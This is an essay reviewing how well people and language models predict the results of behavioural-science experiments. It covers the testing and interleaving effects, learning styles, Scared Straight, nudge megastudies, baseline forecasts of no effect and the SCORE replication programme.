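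Another possibility is that participants feared a confrontation. Milgram noticed that they dreaded seeming rude to the experimenter's face. Grzyb and Dolinski cite an analysis that sorted his versions of the experiment by whether stopping required an open clash with the experimenter. On average, 54.6% of people finished when it did and 11.3% when it did not. This is not a clean test, because researchers sorted the versions long after the results were known. But most people know from experience how hard it is to refuse someone in person, so a forecaster who considered this would have expected far more than one person in 1,000 to finish.

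## Self-testing and mixed practice: when people misjudge their own learning

Milgram's forecasters had probably never been in a situation like his experiment, but people misjudge which ways of studying work despite years of experience with learning. Students remember a text longer if they test themselves on it than if they reread it. They also often learn to tell categories apart better when examples from different categories are mixed than when they study one category at a time. Both findings have largely held up in later studies, though students in the experiments tended to believe the opposite.

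### Rereading a passage or recalling it

In *Test-Enhanced Learning* (Roediger and Karpicke, 2006), 180 students at Washington University in St. Louis spent four periods in a row on a short passage about the sun or sea otters, which contained 30 ideas. In some periods they read the passage, and in others they wrote down everything they could remember, without finding out what they had missed. They then rated how well they expected to remember it in a week, and took a final recall test either five minutes or a week later.

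| What students did in the four periods | Average number of readings | Predicted memory after a week (1 to 7) | Recalled after 5 minutes | Recalled after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read in all four | 14.2 | 4.8 | 83% | 40% |
| Read in three, recalled in one | 10.3 | 4.2 | 78% | 56% |
| Read in one, recalled in three | 3.4 | 4.0 | 71% | 61% |

After a week, students who had recalled the passage three times remembered about 18 of the 30 ideas, and those who had only read it remembered 12 (d = 1.26). The difference between recalling it once and three times could be due to chance, so recalling it once may provide most of the benefit.

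The students' predictions ranked the three groups in the same order as the five-minute test and in the reverse order of the test a week later. The students seem to have judged correctly how well they knew the passage at the time, and assumed that this would last. The ratings show that rereading made students more confident, but not how wrong each student was, because each student used only one method and a 4.8 on a seven-point scale does not correspond to any percentage. Those who practised recall had also just seen that they could not write down about 30% of the ideas.

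In an earlier experiment, 120 students reread one passage and recalled another. They remembered more of the reread passage than the recalled one after five minutes (81% against 75%), but less after two days (54% against 68%) and after a week (42% against 56%). Extra exposure cannot explain the later advantage of recall, known as the testing effect, because students saw the whole passage again when rereading but went over only what they could remember when recalling. Roediger and Karpicke suggest that recalling a passage practises the skill the final test requires, and may also create more routes to the memory.

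### Learning painters' styles

Kornell and Bjork (2008), in *Learning Concepts and Categories*, expected to find a case where grouped study was better, because seeing six paintings by one artist in a row should make it easier to notice what the paintings have in common. They quote a colleague, E.Z. Rothkopf, who called spacing "the friend of recall, but the enemy of induction" (learning a general idea from examples). The logic was so compelling that, as far as they knew, nobody had tested it.

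Kornell and Bjork showed 120 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, 72 landscapes for three seconds each, six by each of 12 little-known or moderately known painters. The students saw the work of six painters one artist at a time and the work of the other six mixed together (interleaved). They then saw new paintings and chose the artist from a list. In the first round of the test, they identified 61% of the paintings by artists they had studied in mixed order and 35% of those by artists they had studied one at a time. Guessing would have given about 8%. Because using both methods in one session might have distorted the result, Kornell and Bjork repeated the experiment with 72 students who each used only one method. Students scored 59% after mixed study and 36% after studying one artist at a time.

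After the test, the researchers explained the two methods to the first group of students and asked which had helped them more. Although 78% had done better with mixing, 78% said that grouping had been as good or better. At least 56% therefore did better with mixing but said it had helped them no more than grouping.

### Mistaking ease for learning

Kornell and Bjork suggest that people judge learning by how easy it feels. The second painting in a row by the same artist is easy to take in because the first is still fresh, and learners assume this ease will last until the test. With mixed paintings, they have to recall an artist they last saw several pictures ago, which feels like failing to learn. Similarly, by the fourteenth reading a passage is familiar and comes to mind easily. *Metacognitive Management of Attention in Online Learning* describes a theory that separates how easily someone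 can retrieve a memory now from how firmly they have stored it. Learners notice the first but can't directly sense the second. Robert Bjork calls methods that slow people down but help them remember "desirable difficulties".

Everyday experience does little to correct the belief that rereading works better than self-testing, because a student who rereads a chapter never sees the mark she would have got by testing herself. A low mark a week later could also be due to a hard exam or a bad night's sleep. If she checks her memory straight after studying, the result will mislead her, since rereading does produce better recall after five minutes. People miss the effect of anchoring on their own judgments for a similar reason, because they never see the estimate they would have made without the anchor.

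Kornell and Bjork's students had better evidence than this, because they had used both methods on similar material and learned the right answer after each guess. But to compare their scores for the two methods, they would have needed to remember which artists had been grouped and which had been mixed. When the researchers asked 28 of them, they were right about 74% of the mixed artists but only 55% of the grouped ones, where guessing would give 50%, so they could not have made the comparison.

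The researchers had studied such illusions for years and still predicted the wrong result. They later suspected that they had been misled by the same sense of ease they had warned others about. Falkovich's advice to imagine taking part in a study would not have helped, because people would imagine the ease but not the later test. A reader who wants to know which method suits her has to run a small experiment, for example by tossing a coin to decide which half of a vocabulary list to learn by each method, then scoring the halves separately a week later.

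The original statistics would have been a better guide than plausibility. The p value for the painters experiment was below 0.0001, and most findings in the Reproducibility Project with an original p value below 0.001 replicated.

### How well the testing effect has replicated

*Does pre-testing promote better retention than post-testing?* cites a meta-analysis by Rowland of 61 studies that compared testing with restudying. The average effect was g = 0.50 (g is a version of d that corrects for small samples), which is a medium effect but well below Roediger and Karpicke's 1.26. Another meta-analysis, by Adesope and colleagues, compared testing with a wider range of methods and found 0.61. When people have to apply what they learned in a new way on the final test, the average is 0.40.

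The effect also occurs outside the laboratory. Yang, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Testing (Quizzing) Boosts Classroom Learning*, combined 222 studies with 48,478 students and concluded that quizzes improve classroom learning. *The Use of Retrieval Practice in the Health Professions* gives the average effect in classrooms as 0.50.

*Testing frequency and student achievement* (Dietrichson, Seerup and colleagues, 2026), a stricter review of 59 studies in primary and secondary schools, found smaller benefits. The average effect was 0.22 in studies that compared students who took practice tests with other students who took none. It was 0.46 in studies where each student learned some material with tests and some without. Part of the gap may come from what the studies measured. When each student learned both ways, 64% of the results came from final tests identical to the practice tests, compared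 with 4% when the studies compared different students. Only 11% of the results concerned a skill such as problem-solving when each student learned both ways, compared with 53% when the studies compared different students.

Results also varied widely between studies. Dietrichson and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new study comparing different students could plausibly lie between −0.49 and 0.92. In those studies, practice tests had an effect of 0.35 against ordinary lessons or an unrelated task, 0.22 against restudying, and only 0.06 against worked examples, which show students how to solve a problem step by step. These comparisons were exploratory, and some rest on few studies. Beginners who have to hold many connected steps in mind may gain more from seeing how the steps fit together than from trying to recall them.

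Mathematics may be a weak spot for the same reason. *A Meta-analytic Review of the Effectiveness of Spacing and Retrieval Practice* (Murray, Horner and Göbel, 2025) found a small to medium benefit from spreading mathematics practice over time. According to a summary by Tips for Teachers, it found no statistically robust advantage for recall over restudying.

Other researchers have found limits to the benefit of self-testing with simpler material. Gupta, Pan and Rickard (2026), in *Semantic relatedness and the efficacy of retrieval practice*, had people learn pairs of words and tested them a day later. Practising recall helped with all the pairs, but 26% less when the two words were closely related. *The Testing Effect for Visual Materials Depends on Preexisting Knowledge* reports an experiment in which people who practised recalling meaningless squiggles did worse on a delayed test than people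 who studied them again.

Sigayret, Parmentier and Silvestre also found no testing effect in two online experiments with participants recruited through the website Prolific (*Testing the testing effect on prolific*, 2026). In the first, 67 students read two texts, answered questions on one and reread definitions from the other. Ten weeks later they scored about the same on both. In the second, 129 adults watched a video about lightning and then either watched it again or wrote down what they remembered. The two groups did equally well two days later.

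Sigayret and colleagues blame the online setting, where people may not make the effort that recall requires. Participants in the first experiment took 14 minutes on average to finish the opening session, which the researchers had expected to take 25, and most people recruited for either experiment dropped out or were excluded. Like the objections to the ego depletion replications, this explanation was proposed after the result and needs its own test. A simpler possibility is that the effect was small. If it was 0.22, as in the school studies, the second experiment had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting it. Everyone in that experiment also received a list of the key ideas to memorise, which may have narrowed the gap.

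### When mixing helps and when it does not

Several groups have replicated the painters experiment. *Is spacing really the “friend of induction”?* (Verkoeijen and Bouwmeester, 2014) reported the first published replication of the version in which people only have to say whether a new painting is by a familiar artist. The study was preregistered and tested 123 people online. Participants recognised 75% of new paintings by artists they had studied in mixed order and 66% of those by artists they had studied in blocks (d = 0.37, compared with 0.41 in the original). Afterwards, 71% thought they had learned more from blocks and 12% thought they had learned more from mixed order.

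That replication is less decisive than it looks. Following Kornell and Bjork, the researchers analysed only the first of four test rounds, because the unfamiliar paintings in each round can blur people's memory of the styles. Mixing led in the first and third rounds but trailed in the second and fourth. Averaged over all four, the two conditions scored about 66.5% and 65.5%. The evidence is stronger for the original task, in which people named the artist.

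In *Similarity matters*, Brunmair and Richter (2019) combined 59 studies of mixed practice, with 8,466 participants in total. The average effect size was 0.42, but it depended heavily on what people were learning.

| Material | Average effect of mixing (g) |
|---|---|
| Paintings | 0.67 |
| Photographs, for example of birds | 0.35 |
| Mathematical tasks | 0.34 |
| Explanatory texts | No clear effect |
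| Words | −0.39 (grouping was better) |

Publication bias may have inflated the overall average. Correcting for it lowered the average to 0.29, but when Brunmair and Richter checked each kind of material separately, they found signs of bias only for artificial pictures.

The main explanation for these differences is that mixing draws attention to how categories differ, and grouping to what the members of one category share. Mixing should therefore help more when categories look alike, as with two similar painters or species of bird, and Brunmair and Richter found that it did. It helped less when the members of each category were similar to one another. The effect was largest when the examples followed one another immediately (0.73). With time gaps between them, it fell to 0.22 and was no longer significant, which suggests that direct comparison matters more than the passage of time.

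Grouping examples can work better than mixing them when the hard part is finding what they have in common. Kornell and Bjork themselves devised such a case, in which students had to find the one word that completes "cracker", "wood", "side", "ant", "truck" and "arm" ("fire"). When the six clues for a word came in a row, students later remembered 34% of the answers, compared with 22% when clues for different words were mixed, because mixing made the puzzles almost impossible to solve.

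Later work supports the benefit of mixing for categories that are hard to tell apart. Do and Thomas (2023), in *The Underappreciated Benefits of Interleaving for Category Learning*, found that mixing consistently beat grouping in three experiments on classifying rocks. The advantage also seems to last. *Whether Interleaving or Blocking Is More Effective for Long-Term Learning* (2025) reviews tests given a day or more after study and finds that the advantage tends to be about as large as on immediate tests. One study it covers found that mixed mathematics practice still had an advantage after 30 days.

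Teachers nevertheless mostly group. *Interleaved practice enhances memory and problem-solving ability in undergraduate physics* describes grouping as ubiquitous in mathematics, science and language courses.

### Learning styles

The popular idea of learning styles has done much worse in experiments. It holds that some people learn better by seeing and others by listening, and that each group learns most from teaching that matches its style. In surveys, large majorities of teachers say they believe it.

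In 2008 Harold Pashler, Mark McDaniel, Doug Rohrer and Robert Bjork set out what would count as evidence for learning styles. Researchers would have to sort people by style, assign them at random to different teaching methods and give everyone the same test. Visual learners would have to do best with one method and verbal learners with another. If everybody learns more from a diagram, that is a reason to teach with diagrams, but it isn't evidence for learning styles. They found very few studies with the right design, and several of those contradicted the theory.

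Beth Rogowsky and colleagues ran such a test in 2015, in which adults either listened to part of a book or read it. People did not understand more when they used the format they preferred. In 2024, Virginia Clinton-Lisell and Christine Litzinger pooled the available studies and found a small average benefit from matching, but only about a quarter of the outcomes showed the pattern that Pashler and his colleagues had asked for. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger concluded that the benefit was too small and too rare to justify the effort of teaching this way.

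People may believe in learning styles because they mistake ease for learning, as they do with rereading. Someone who likes diagrams finds them easier to follow and never finds out how much she would have remembered from a written explanation. People accurately report their preferences, which makes the theory easy to believe, but they can't tell from enjoying a lesson whether matching it to their preference improves their memory.

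## Forecasting interventions: Scared Straight, the gym study and the guess of no effect

Governments and companies also adopt programmes because they sound likely to work, as teachers did with learning styles. Judging a programme before researchers have tested it means predicting the result of a new experiment, which is harder than predicting a replication because there is no earlier result to go on.

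### Prison visits to deter crime

Scared Straight programmes take young offenders, and children at risk of offending, into prisons to see how inmates live and to talk to some of them. The visits are meant to deter the young people from crime. It is easy to believe they would, since teenagers rarely know what prison is like, and a frightening afternoon there should make the punishment feel real. The visits also seem unlikely to do any harm.

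Researchers tested the visits in randomised trials, where chance decides who goes, so the two groups differ at the start only by luck. Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2022) combined the trials in *'Scared Straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency*, a systematic review published by Cochrane, and concluded that the programmes "increase delinquency relative to doing nothing at all". A parallel version for the Campbell Collaboration, *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (2013), covers nine American experiments with 946 people aged 14 to 20.

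The reviewers measured the harm with an odds ratio, which divides the odds of offending after a visit by the odds without one. A ratio of 1 would mean that the visits made no difference. Petrosino and colleagues checked whether the result depended on two weaker trials, one with inadequate randomisation and one that had lost many of its participants:

| Trials left out | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
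|---|---|---|
| The one with inadequate randomisation | 1.47 | 1.03 to 2.11 |
| The one that lost many participants | 1.96 | 1.25 to 3.08 |
| Both | 1.68 | 1.10 to 2.58 |

If 30 in every 100 young people would offend without a visit, an odds ratio of 1.68 means about 42 in 100 would offend after one. The interval in the last row corresponds to between 32 and 52 in 100, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size.

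According to *Scared Straight programmes*, a summary by a research unit at Manchester Metropolitan University, the latest trial dates from 1983, and nobody knows why the visits increased offending. Explanations are easy to think of once the result is known. Some teenagers may have admired the toughest inmates, or decided that adults already saw them as criminals. A finding that the visits made no difference would have sounded just as natural, because teenagers forget most of what adults tell them. The programme therefore fails the reversed-result check that Lazarsfeld's list suggests.

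People who run the visits are unlikely to notice the harm. In the example above, 58 of every 100 visitors stay out of trouble, and the staff can credit the visit for all of them. They would need a comparison group to see that 70 would have stayed out of trouble without it. In the 2013 edition of the Cochrane review, Petrosino and colleagues noted that the programmes remained in use despite the research.

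### Predicting what makes people work harder

Scared Straight is a single case, and it is famous because it went wrong. To find out how well people generally predict the results of experiments, researchers have to collect forecasts for many treatments before anyone knows the results.

In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) studied forecasts for an experiment with a dull task. Nearly 10,000 online workers had ten minutes to press the "a" and "b" keys alternately, scoring a point for each pair. The instructions came in 18 versions that differed by about one paragraph. Some offered payment by the point, some delayed the payment, some gave money to charity, and some told workers how others had done. With about 550 people per version, the researchers could measure the effects precisely.

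A group of 208 academics saw the results of three versions of the experiment and predicted the results of the other 15. The study also collected predictions from 147 doctoral students, 158 undergraduates, 160 business students and 762 online workers. The academics' average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than 96% of the individual academics. Averaging the forecasts of just five people gave much of this improvement.

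Averaging forecasts works because individual errors, some too high and some too low, largely cancel out, but it cannot remove an error that everyone shares.

Expertise helped less than the academics expected. Full professors were, if anything, less accurate than assistant professors, and neither citations nor work on the relevant topic made a difference. The academics predicted the number of points more accurately than the undergraduates, business students and online workers, but DellaVigna and Pope found that they were no better at ranking the treatments, which is what someone choosing between them needs to do. The correlation between predicted and actual rank was about 0.4 for a typical individual in each of the four groups, while for the averaged forecasts it was 0.83 among academics and 0.95 among online workers. The online workers tended to misjudge the general level of effort, which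 does not affect the ranking. The laypeople in the Amsterdam experiment similarly ranked findings well but expected too many to replicate.

### The gym study

The 2021 gym study gave forecasters a much harder task. It was a megastudy, which *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) defines as a field experiment that tests many treatments at once in one large sample and measures the same outcome for each. Katherine Milkman and her colleagues randomly assigned 61,293 members of an American gym chain to 53 four-week programmes or a control group. The programmes combined text messages, emails and small rewards, usually worth well under two dollars.

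*Megastudy scepticism* (Collins, 2022), a critical post on the study, reports that 24 of the 53 programmes significantly increased attendance, adding between 0.14 and 0.40 visits a week to the control group's average of 1.48. The best programme paid members an extra nine cents for coming back after a missed workout, according to Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site. Scimex's *Which programs give gym-goers the biggest boost?* reports that only 8% of the programmes had a measurable effect after the four weeks were over.

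Milkman and her colleagues asked laypeople, public health academics and professionals in applied behavioural science to predict the programmes' effects. All three groups expected effects roughly ten times too large, and they did not predict which programmes would work better.

Collins accepts the first conclusion but thinks the second is premature. Each programme had only about 1,000 participants, enough to detect a difference of about 0.32 visits between two programmes, but the best and worst differed by only about 0.43. Only 13 of the 53 programmes were statistically distinguishable from any other. Each forecaster also judged only three programmes, so a typical programme received just 17 forecasts from laypeople, nine from academics and five from professionals.

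Because of this design, most forecasters could not make the comparisons that mattered. Some gym members received messages saying that most Americans exercise often, and others that few do. Psychologists would usually expect the first message to work better, because people tend to follow the majority. The forecasters gave the second a slightly higher average forecast, but none of them had seen both. Members who read that many people exercise came to the gym slightly less than the control group. In the button-pressing study, every forecaster predicted all 15 treatments and knew three of the results, which probably explains much of the difference in success between the two groups of forecasters.

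### Vaccine reminders and free rides

Two later megastudies on vaccination had opposite results for laypeople's forecasts. The first tested 22 text messages reminding nearly 700,000 Walmart pharmacy customers to get a flu vaccine. Collins reports that laypeople's predictions for the messages correlated at 0.6 with the actual vaccination rates and were about right on the average increase. Forecasts by the scientists who had designed the messages did not correlate with the results.

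The second, *Megastudy shows that reminders boost vaccination but adding free rides does not* (Milkman, Ellis and colleagues, 2024), covered 3.66 million CVS pharmacy patients who were due a COVID-19 booster. Some received a plain text reminder, some a reminder with extra wording, and 50,000 were also offered a free return trip by taxi app. A free ride sounds certain to help, since people who live far from a vaccination site are less likely to go. The White House had run a similar scheme in 2021 without evaluating it.

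Both laypeople and behavioural scientists with doctorates expected the free ride to work best. It raised the vaccination rate by 0.97 percentage points, and the plain reminder raised it by 1.01. The forecasters also expected far too much from every message:

| | Free ride | Reminders only |
|---|---|---|
| Laypeople's forecast | 20.1 points | 12.2 points |
| Scientists' forecast | 6.6 points | 3.4 points |
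| Actual increase | 1.0 points | about 1.1 points |

The laypeople's forecasts correlated with the actual effects at −0.01, and the scientists' at 0.24. The best and worst messages differed by only 0.26 percentage points, so there was little to predict apart from the ride. Milkman and colleagues suggest that forecasters overlooked how few people in the control group got a booster, only about 5% in 30 days. Reminders have added as much as four percentage points in places where more people were getting vaccinated anyway.

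Two facts suggested that the ride would not help. Cash payments, which people could have spent on a taxi, had already failed to raise COVID-19 vaccination in the United States, and all the patients had managed to get their first vaccinations. Someone imagining a person with no car would miss that hardly any of the patients had stayed away for lack of transport.

### Predicting social trends

Social scientists have also tried to predict changes in society. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports two tournaments held during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Teams received monthly American data on 12 measures, including life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. In May 2020, 86 teams forecast the next year, and in November, 120 teams forecast the next six months.

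The organisers compared the teams with three simple methods: repeating the historical average, extending a straight line, and continuing from the latest value with random steps. The scientists beat all three methods on only one of the 12 measures in the first tournament and on five in the second. They were no more accurate overall than 802 members of the public, although they did better on four measures, most clearly life satisfaction.

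About half of the teams relied on theory or intuition alone, and their forecasts were not significantly better than the public's. Teams that used past data did better than the public, and simple statistical models beat complicated ones. Publications on the topic and experience in earlier tournaments helped a little, but confidence did not.

The timing made forecasting unusually hard, because many measures moved sharply in the spring and summer of 2020 and forecasters who started from the latest figures missed these changes. Teams with six more months of data made better predictions for the same period. The forecasters were also predicting trends, not the effects of a treatment, so the tournaments are weaker evidence about intuitions on cause and effect than the gym study is.

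### Bowen's comparison with simple rules

Repeating the historical average means predicting no change. The equivalent rule for an experiment is to predict that the treatment will have no effect. Dillon Bowen, then at the Wharton School, tested this rule in *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022), which reanalysed forecasts by 640 behavioural scientists in five studies.

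Three of the studies concerned nudges, small changes in wording or presentation that steer people's choices without forcing them. Bowen used the gym programmes, the flu messages and 126 trials run by two American nudge units, which test such ideas for public bodies. He scored each forecast by its squared error, the square of the difference between forecast and result.

| Study | Forecasters | Average forecast | Average effect found | Forecasters' squared error | Squared error of guessing zero |
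|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym programmes | 90 | 2.5 extra visits a week | 0.17 | 6.02 | 0.03 |
| Flu-vaccine messages | 24 | 4.5 points | 2.1 | 64.24 | 4.80 |
| Nudge-unit trials | 237 | 5.0 points | 1.6 | 54.59 | 7.48 |

In all three, guessing that nothing would work was significantly more accurate than the scientists' forecasts.

For the button-pressing task, Bowen drew straight lines between the three results the economists had seen, as if workers cared only about their pay. The economists' forecasts were no better than Bowen's. They also overestimated psychological influences, predicting that paying people two weeks late would lower their scores by 71 points, when it lowered them by 25, from 2,029.

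The fifth study used forecasts for 44 findings from the Reproducibility Project. Psychologists gave the average finding a 54% chance of replicating, while Bowen estimated the real chance at 32%. The psychologists' Brier score was 0.31, the same as for assuming that every published finding is false, and worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

### Why guessing zero is hard to beat

A forecast is closer to the truth than zero only if it has the right direction and is less than twice the size of the real effect. If a message raises vaccination by 2.1 points, a forecast must be between 0 and 4.2 to be more accurate than a guess of no effect. The average forecast for the flu messages was 4.5, just outside this range. For the nudge-unit trials, the upper limit was about 3.2 and the average forecast was 5.0. For the gym study, the upper limit was a third of a visit and the average forecast was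 2.5 visits.

When an effect is small, the range of forecasts that are more accurate than a guess of no effect is so narrow that even someone with a good sense of what motivates people will usually guess outside it. Anyone who expects a benefit from a harmful programme, such as Scared Straight, does worse than someone who expects no effect.

Bowen scored each forecaster separately, so part of their error was scatter that averaging would have removed. But the optimism they shared would have remained, and the squared error of an averaged forecast cannot be lower than the square of that bias. That minimum is about 5.4 for the gym, 5.8 for the flu messages and 11.4 for the nudge trials. Even averaged forecasts would therefore have done worse than guessing zero, although the margin for the flu messages is small.

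That case also depends on which average is used. Collins reports that the scientists in the flu study underestimated the increase by about 25%, whereas Bowen finds that they overestimated it. A few enormous guesses would explain the contradiction, because they raise a mean but hardly affect a median. Bowen's 95% interval for the scientists' squared error runs from 15 to 185, which suggests there were such guesses. If so, the median forecast would have been much more accurate than a guess of no effect.

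Bowen first suggests that behavioural scientists expect such large effects because they think about the treatment and forget everything else. A gym member who gets an encouraging text still has a job, a family and bad weather to deal with over the next four weeks. Forecasters have also learned what to expect from journals, which prefer striking results. Bowen cites an estimate by Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos, who assembled the nudge-unit trials, that academic publications overstate the effects of nudges by a factor of six. People who doubt that behavioural science works are also less likely to make a career of it.

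Experience of running trials may reduce overestimation, but it doesn't eliminate it. Scientists who had run more than five trials overestimated the effects by 2.2 points, about 1.4 points less than those who had run none, but that difference was not statistically significant.

Laypeople share the first of these problems, which would explain their forecasts in the gym and booster studies. They have read fewer journals, but they were still too optimistic about free rides.

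Bowen recommends starting from a guess of no effect and adjusting it for each case, as good political forecasters start from a base rate. Shrinking one's first guess has a similar effect, but the right amount varies. Dividing the scientists' average forecast by three would have been about right for the nudge-unit trials, by two for the flu messages and by 15 for the gym programmes.

### Where the guess of no effect fails

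Guessing zero can be accurate and still lead to a bad decision. All 22 flu messages and all eight booster messages increased vaccination. The booster reminders raised it by 1.05 percentage points, so sending them to a million patients would lead about 10,500 more of them to get the vaccine within a month, and texts cost very little. A pharmacy that followed the guess of no effect would not send them, even though that guess had a smaller error than the experts' forecasts.

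The forecast also depends on what the treatment is compared with. The free ride had a clear effect compared with no message, but none compared with a plain reminder. A forecaster can therefore expect a reminder to help a little and the extra feature to add nothing.

The guess of no effect also gives every treatment the same score, so it is useless for choosing between them. Averaged forecasts ranked the treatments very well in the button-pressing study and fairly well in the flu study, even though people misjudged the size of the effects. Common sense is useful for ranking treatments that differ substantially, such as payment and a friendly message.

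Finally, some effects are large. The people at Milgram's lectures expected the experimenter's instructions to have almost no influence on how many people would give the strongest shock, and they were wrong by more than 60 percentage points. Bowen's evidence comes mostly from texts, emails and small rewards that had to compete with everything else in people's lives. No effect is a poor first guess for a treatment in which an experimenter stands behind someone for half an hour and insists that he continue.

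### Language models as forecasters

Language models have recently become good at this kind of forecasting. Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate Americans' answers in 70 survey experiments for *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (2024). Its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the 476 measured effects, as good as or better than human forecasts. A version appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained a small model on individual answers from 210 experiments for *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), and its predictions for unseen studies matched the distribution of human answers 26% better than before the training. A high correlation like the one Hewitt and colleagues found does not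 show that the predicted sizes are right, and people do worst at predicting sizes. Vivalt tested sizes in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) by giving models the registered plans of economics experiments and comparing their forecasts with results released after the models' training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error was 0.021 (in squared standard deviations), against 0.040 for always guessing zero and 0.035 for guessing the average effect in the other papers. Vivalt did not compare the models with human forecasters, and a few papers with large errors account for much of the average error. Still, the model beat the guess of no effect, which Bowen's experts had not done, and its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, about a quarter of what psychologists call a small effect.

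## The SCORE programme: human and machine forecasts of replication at large scale

Until 2019, researchers had tested forecasts of replications on a few dozen findings at a time, mostly from psychology and economics. That year the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, began a much larger test called Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence (SCORE). In the Association for Psychological Science's interview *A More Mature Approach to Credibility Is Needed* (2026), the psychologist Brian Nosek, one of the programme's leaders, said its goal was to see whether researchers could create automated indicators of credibility.

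SCORE researchers took claims from 3,900 papers published in 62 journals between 2009 and 2018, in fields from criminology to marketing. Two teams collected forecasts from people, three built machines to make forecasts, and hundreds of researchers repeated a sample of the studies, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). The forecasting ended in 2022, and the main results came out in April 2026.

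### What replicated

For *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) picked papers at random, but teams could repeat only the studies for which they had the money, skills and equipment. They finished replications of 274 claims from 164 papers, 58 of them in psychology. For 98 papers they collected new data, and for the other 66 they tested the claims on existing data that the original authors had not used.

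Of the 274 claims, 151 replicated (55%). Some papers contributed several claims, so Tyner and colleagues also calculated the rate with every paper weighted equally. It was 49%, both overall and in psychology. The median effect, measured as a correlation, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. In Cohen's d, that is from about 0.5 (medium) to 0.2 (small).

Most of the failures showed no clear effect, but about one in five showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. These reversals occurred in 9.7% of all papers. If the true effect were zero, chance would produce a significant reversal only 2.5% of the time, so some of the original claims are probably wrong about the direction, at least for the people or the data in the replication.

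The 49% replication rate depends on the usual definition of success. Tyner and colleagues tried 12 other measures and got rates from 29% to 75%. The highest comes from pooling the original study with the replication, which counts the original evidence towards its own confirmation. The lowest comes from checking whether the original effect lies inside the replication's confidence interval, so a replication can fail by finding a larger effect.

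López-Nicolás (2026) tested these measures in a numerical study modelled on the SCORE data and found that, with typical sample sizes, they cannot reliably determine whether a claim replicated. This limits how accurate any forecaster can be. If 60% of the claims are true and a replication detects 80% of the true effects, about 49% of the claims would replicate, as in SCORE. Someone who knew which claims were true would still predict only 87% of the outcomes correctly.

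Social Science Space's *Using prediction markets to forecast replication across fields* (2020) also describes a survey in which researchers predicted each field's replication rate. They expected economics to have the highest rate, at 58%, and psychology and education the lowest, at 42% each. Economics had the lowest rate (42.5%) and education the highest (63%). But only 13 education papers had a replication attempt, and the differences among the six fields could easily be due to chance, so the forecasters may have been wrong to expect large differences.

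### How repliCATS collected forecasts

The repliCATS project, led by Fiona Fidler at the University of Melbourne, collected forecasts from small groups. Fraser, Bush and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting reliability through structured expert elicitation*, describe the procedure, which has four steps:

1. Each member of the group reads the claim and the paper alone. They estimate the lowest and highest plausible chance that the claim will replicate, then give a best estimate and their reasons.
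2. The group sees everyone's estimates and reasons, and discusses them.
3. Each person privately makes a second set of estimates.
4. The researchers combine the second estimates with a formula, so the group does not have to agree.

Asking for the lowest estimate first makes people think of reasons the claim might fail, and asking for the highest makes them think of reasons it might hold. The private second estimate lets people learn from the discussion without giving in to the group's loudest member. Groups took just under 30 minutes per claim on average, and the project assessed 3,000 claims in 18 months.

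The formula in the last step can be a plain average, or it can give more weight to some people, such as those who offered a wide range of reasons or were open to changing their minds. Another version also uses the original study's sample size and effect size. The team's dataset, *repliCATS-SCORE*, contains forecasts from 38 formulas.

Wintle, Smith and colleagues (2023) report a July 2019 pilot of the method in *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*. Five groups of five people judged 25 claims from earlier replication projects, and their combined forecasts were right for 84% of the claims. People who considered a wider range of reasons were more accurate. Accurate participants also mentioned effect size and the reputation of the research field more often than others did.

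Fraser and colleagues warn against relying on the 84%. Most of the claims and most of the participants came from psychology, and the replication results were public. The organisers left out ten claims that had attracted media attention and asked participants who knew an outcome to stay out of the discussion, but someone who half-remembered a failed replication could still have given a low estimate.

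### Replication Markets

The other human team, Replication Markets, also forecast about 3,000 claims. Its participants first answered surveys that rewarded good answers, then traded in prediction markets like the earlier ones, which had covered 103 findings.

The size of the programme made trading harder than before. Researchers would repeat only a small share of the claims, so most contracts would never settle, and a trader who studied one paper closely would probably earn nothing. In repliCATS, people had to spend time on every claim they were given and could ask one another for reasons, whereas traders in a market learn from others mainly through the price.

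In April 2021, the team's leader, Charles Twardy, wrote that accuracy should rise from the earlier markets' 73% to between 80% and 90%, partly because those markets had been one-off events that gave traders no feedback.

### Accuracy on 37 replications

The two teams compared their forecasts with the results of 37 replications with high statistical power. Fallon Mody and colleagues report the comparison in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (2026):

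| | Replication Markets | repliCATS |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, median | 73% | 68% |
| Correct predictions, range | 68% to 76% | 59% to 78% |
| Area under the curve, median | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Area under the curve, range | 0.72 to 0.82 | 0.68 to 0.81 |

The area under the curve measures how well forecasts rank the claims. It is the probability that a randomly chosen claim that replicated received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen claim that failed. Guessing would score 0.5.

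The Center for Open Science's announcement gives success rates of 76% and 78%, based on each method's best-performing measure. It names repliCATS first, but the ranges in the table show that repliCATS had the 78% rate and Replication Markets the 76% rate.

Choosing the best measure after seeing the outcomes makes a method look better than it is, because with only 37 claims some measures will score well by luck. Suppose a team has 20 versions of its forecasts, each with a true accuracy of 68%. If the versions' scores were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 82% on average. Real versions draw on the same judgements, so their scores are correlated, but even with a correlation of 0.8 the best would score about 74%. The 78% for repliCATS means that it forecast 29 of the 37 claims correctly, four more than its median.

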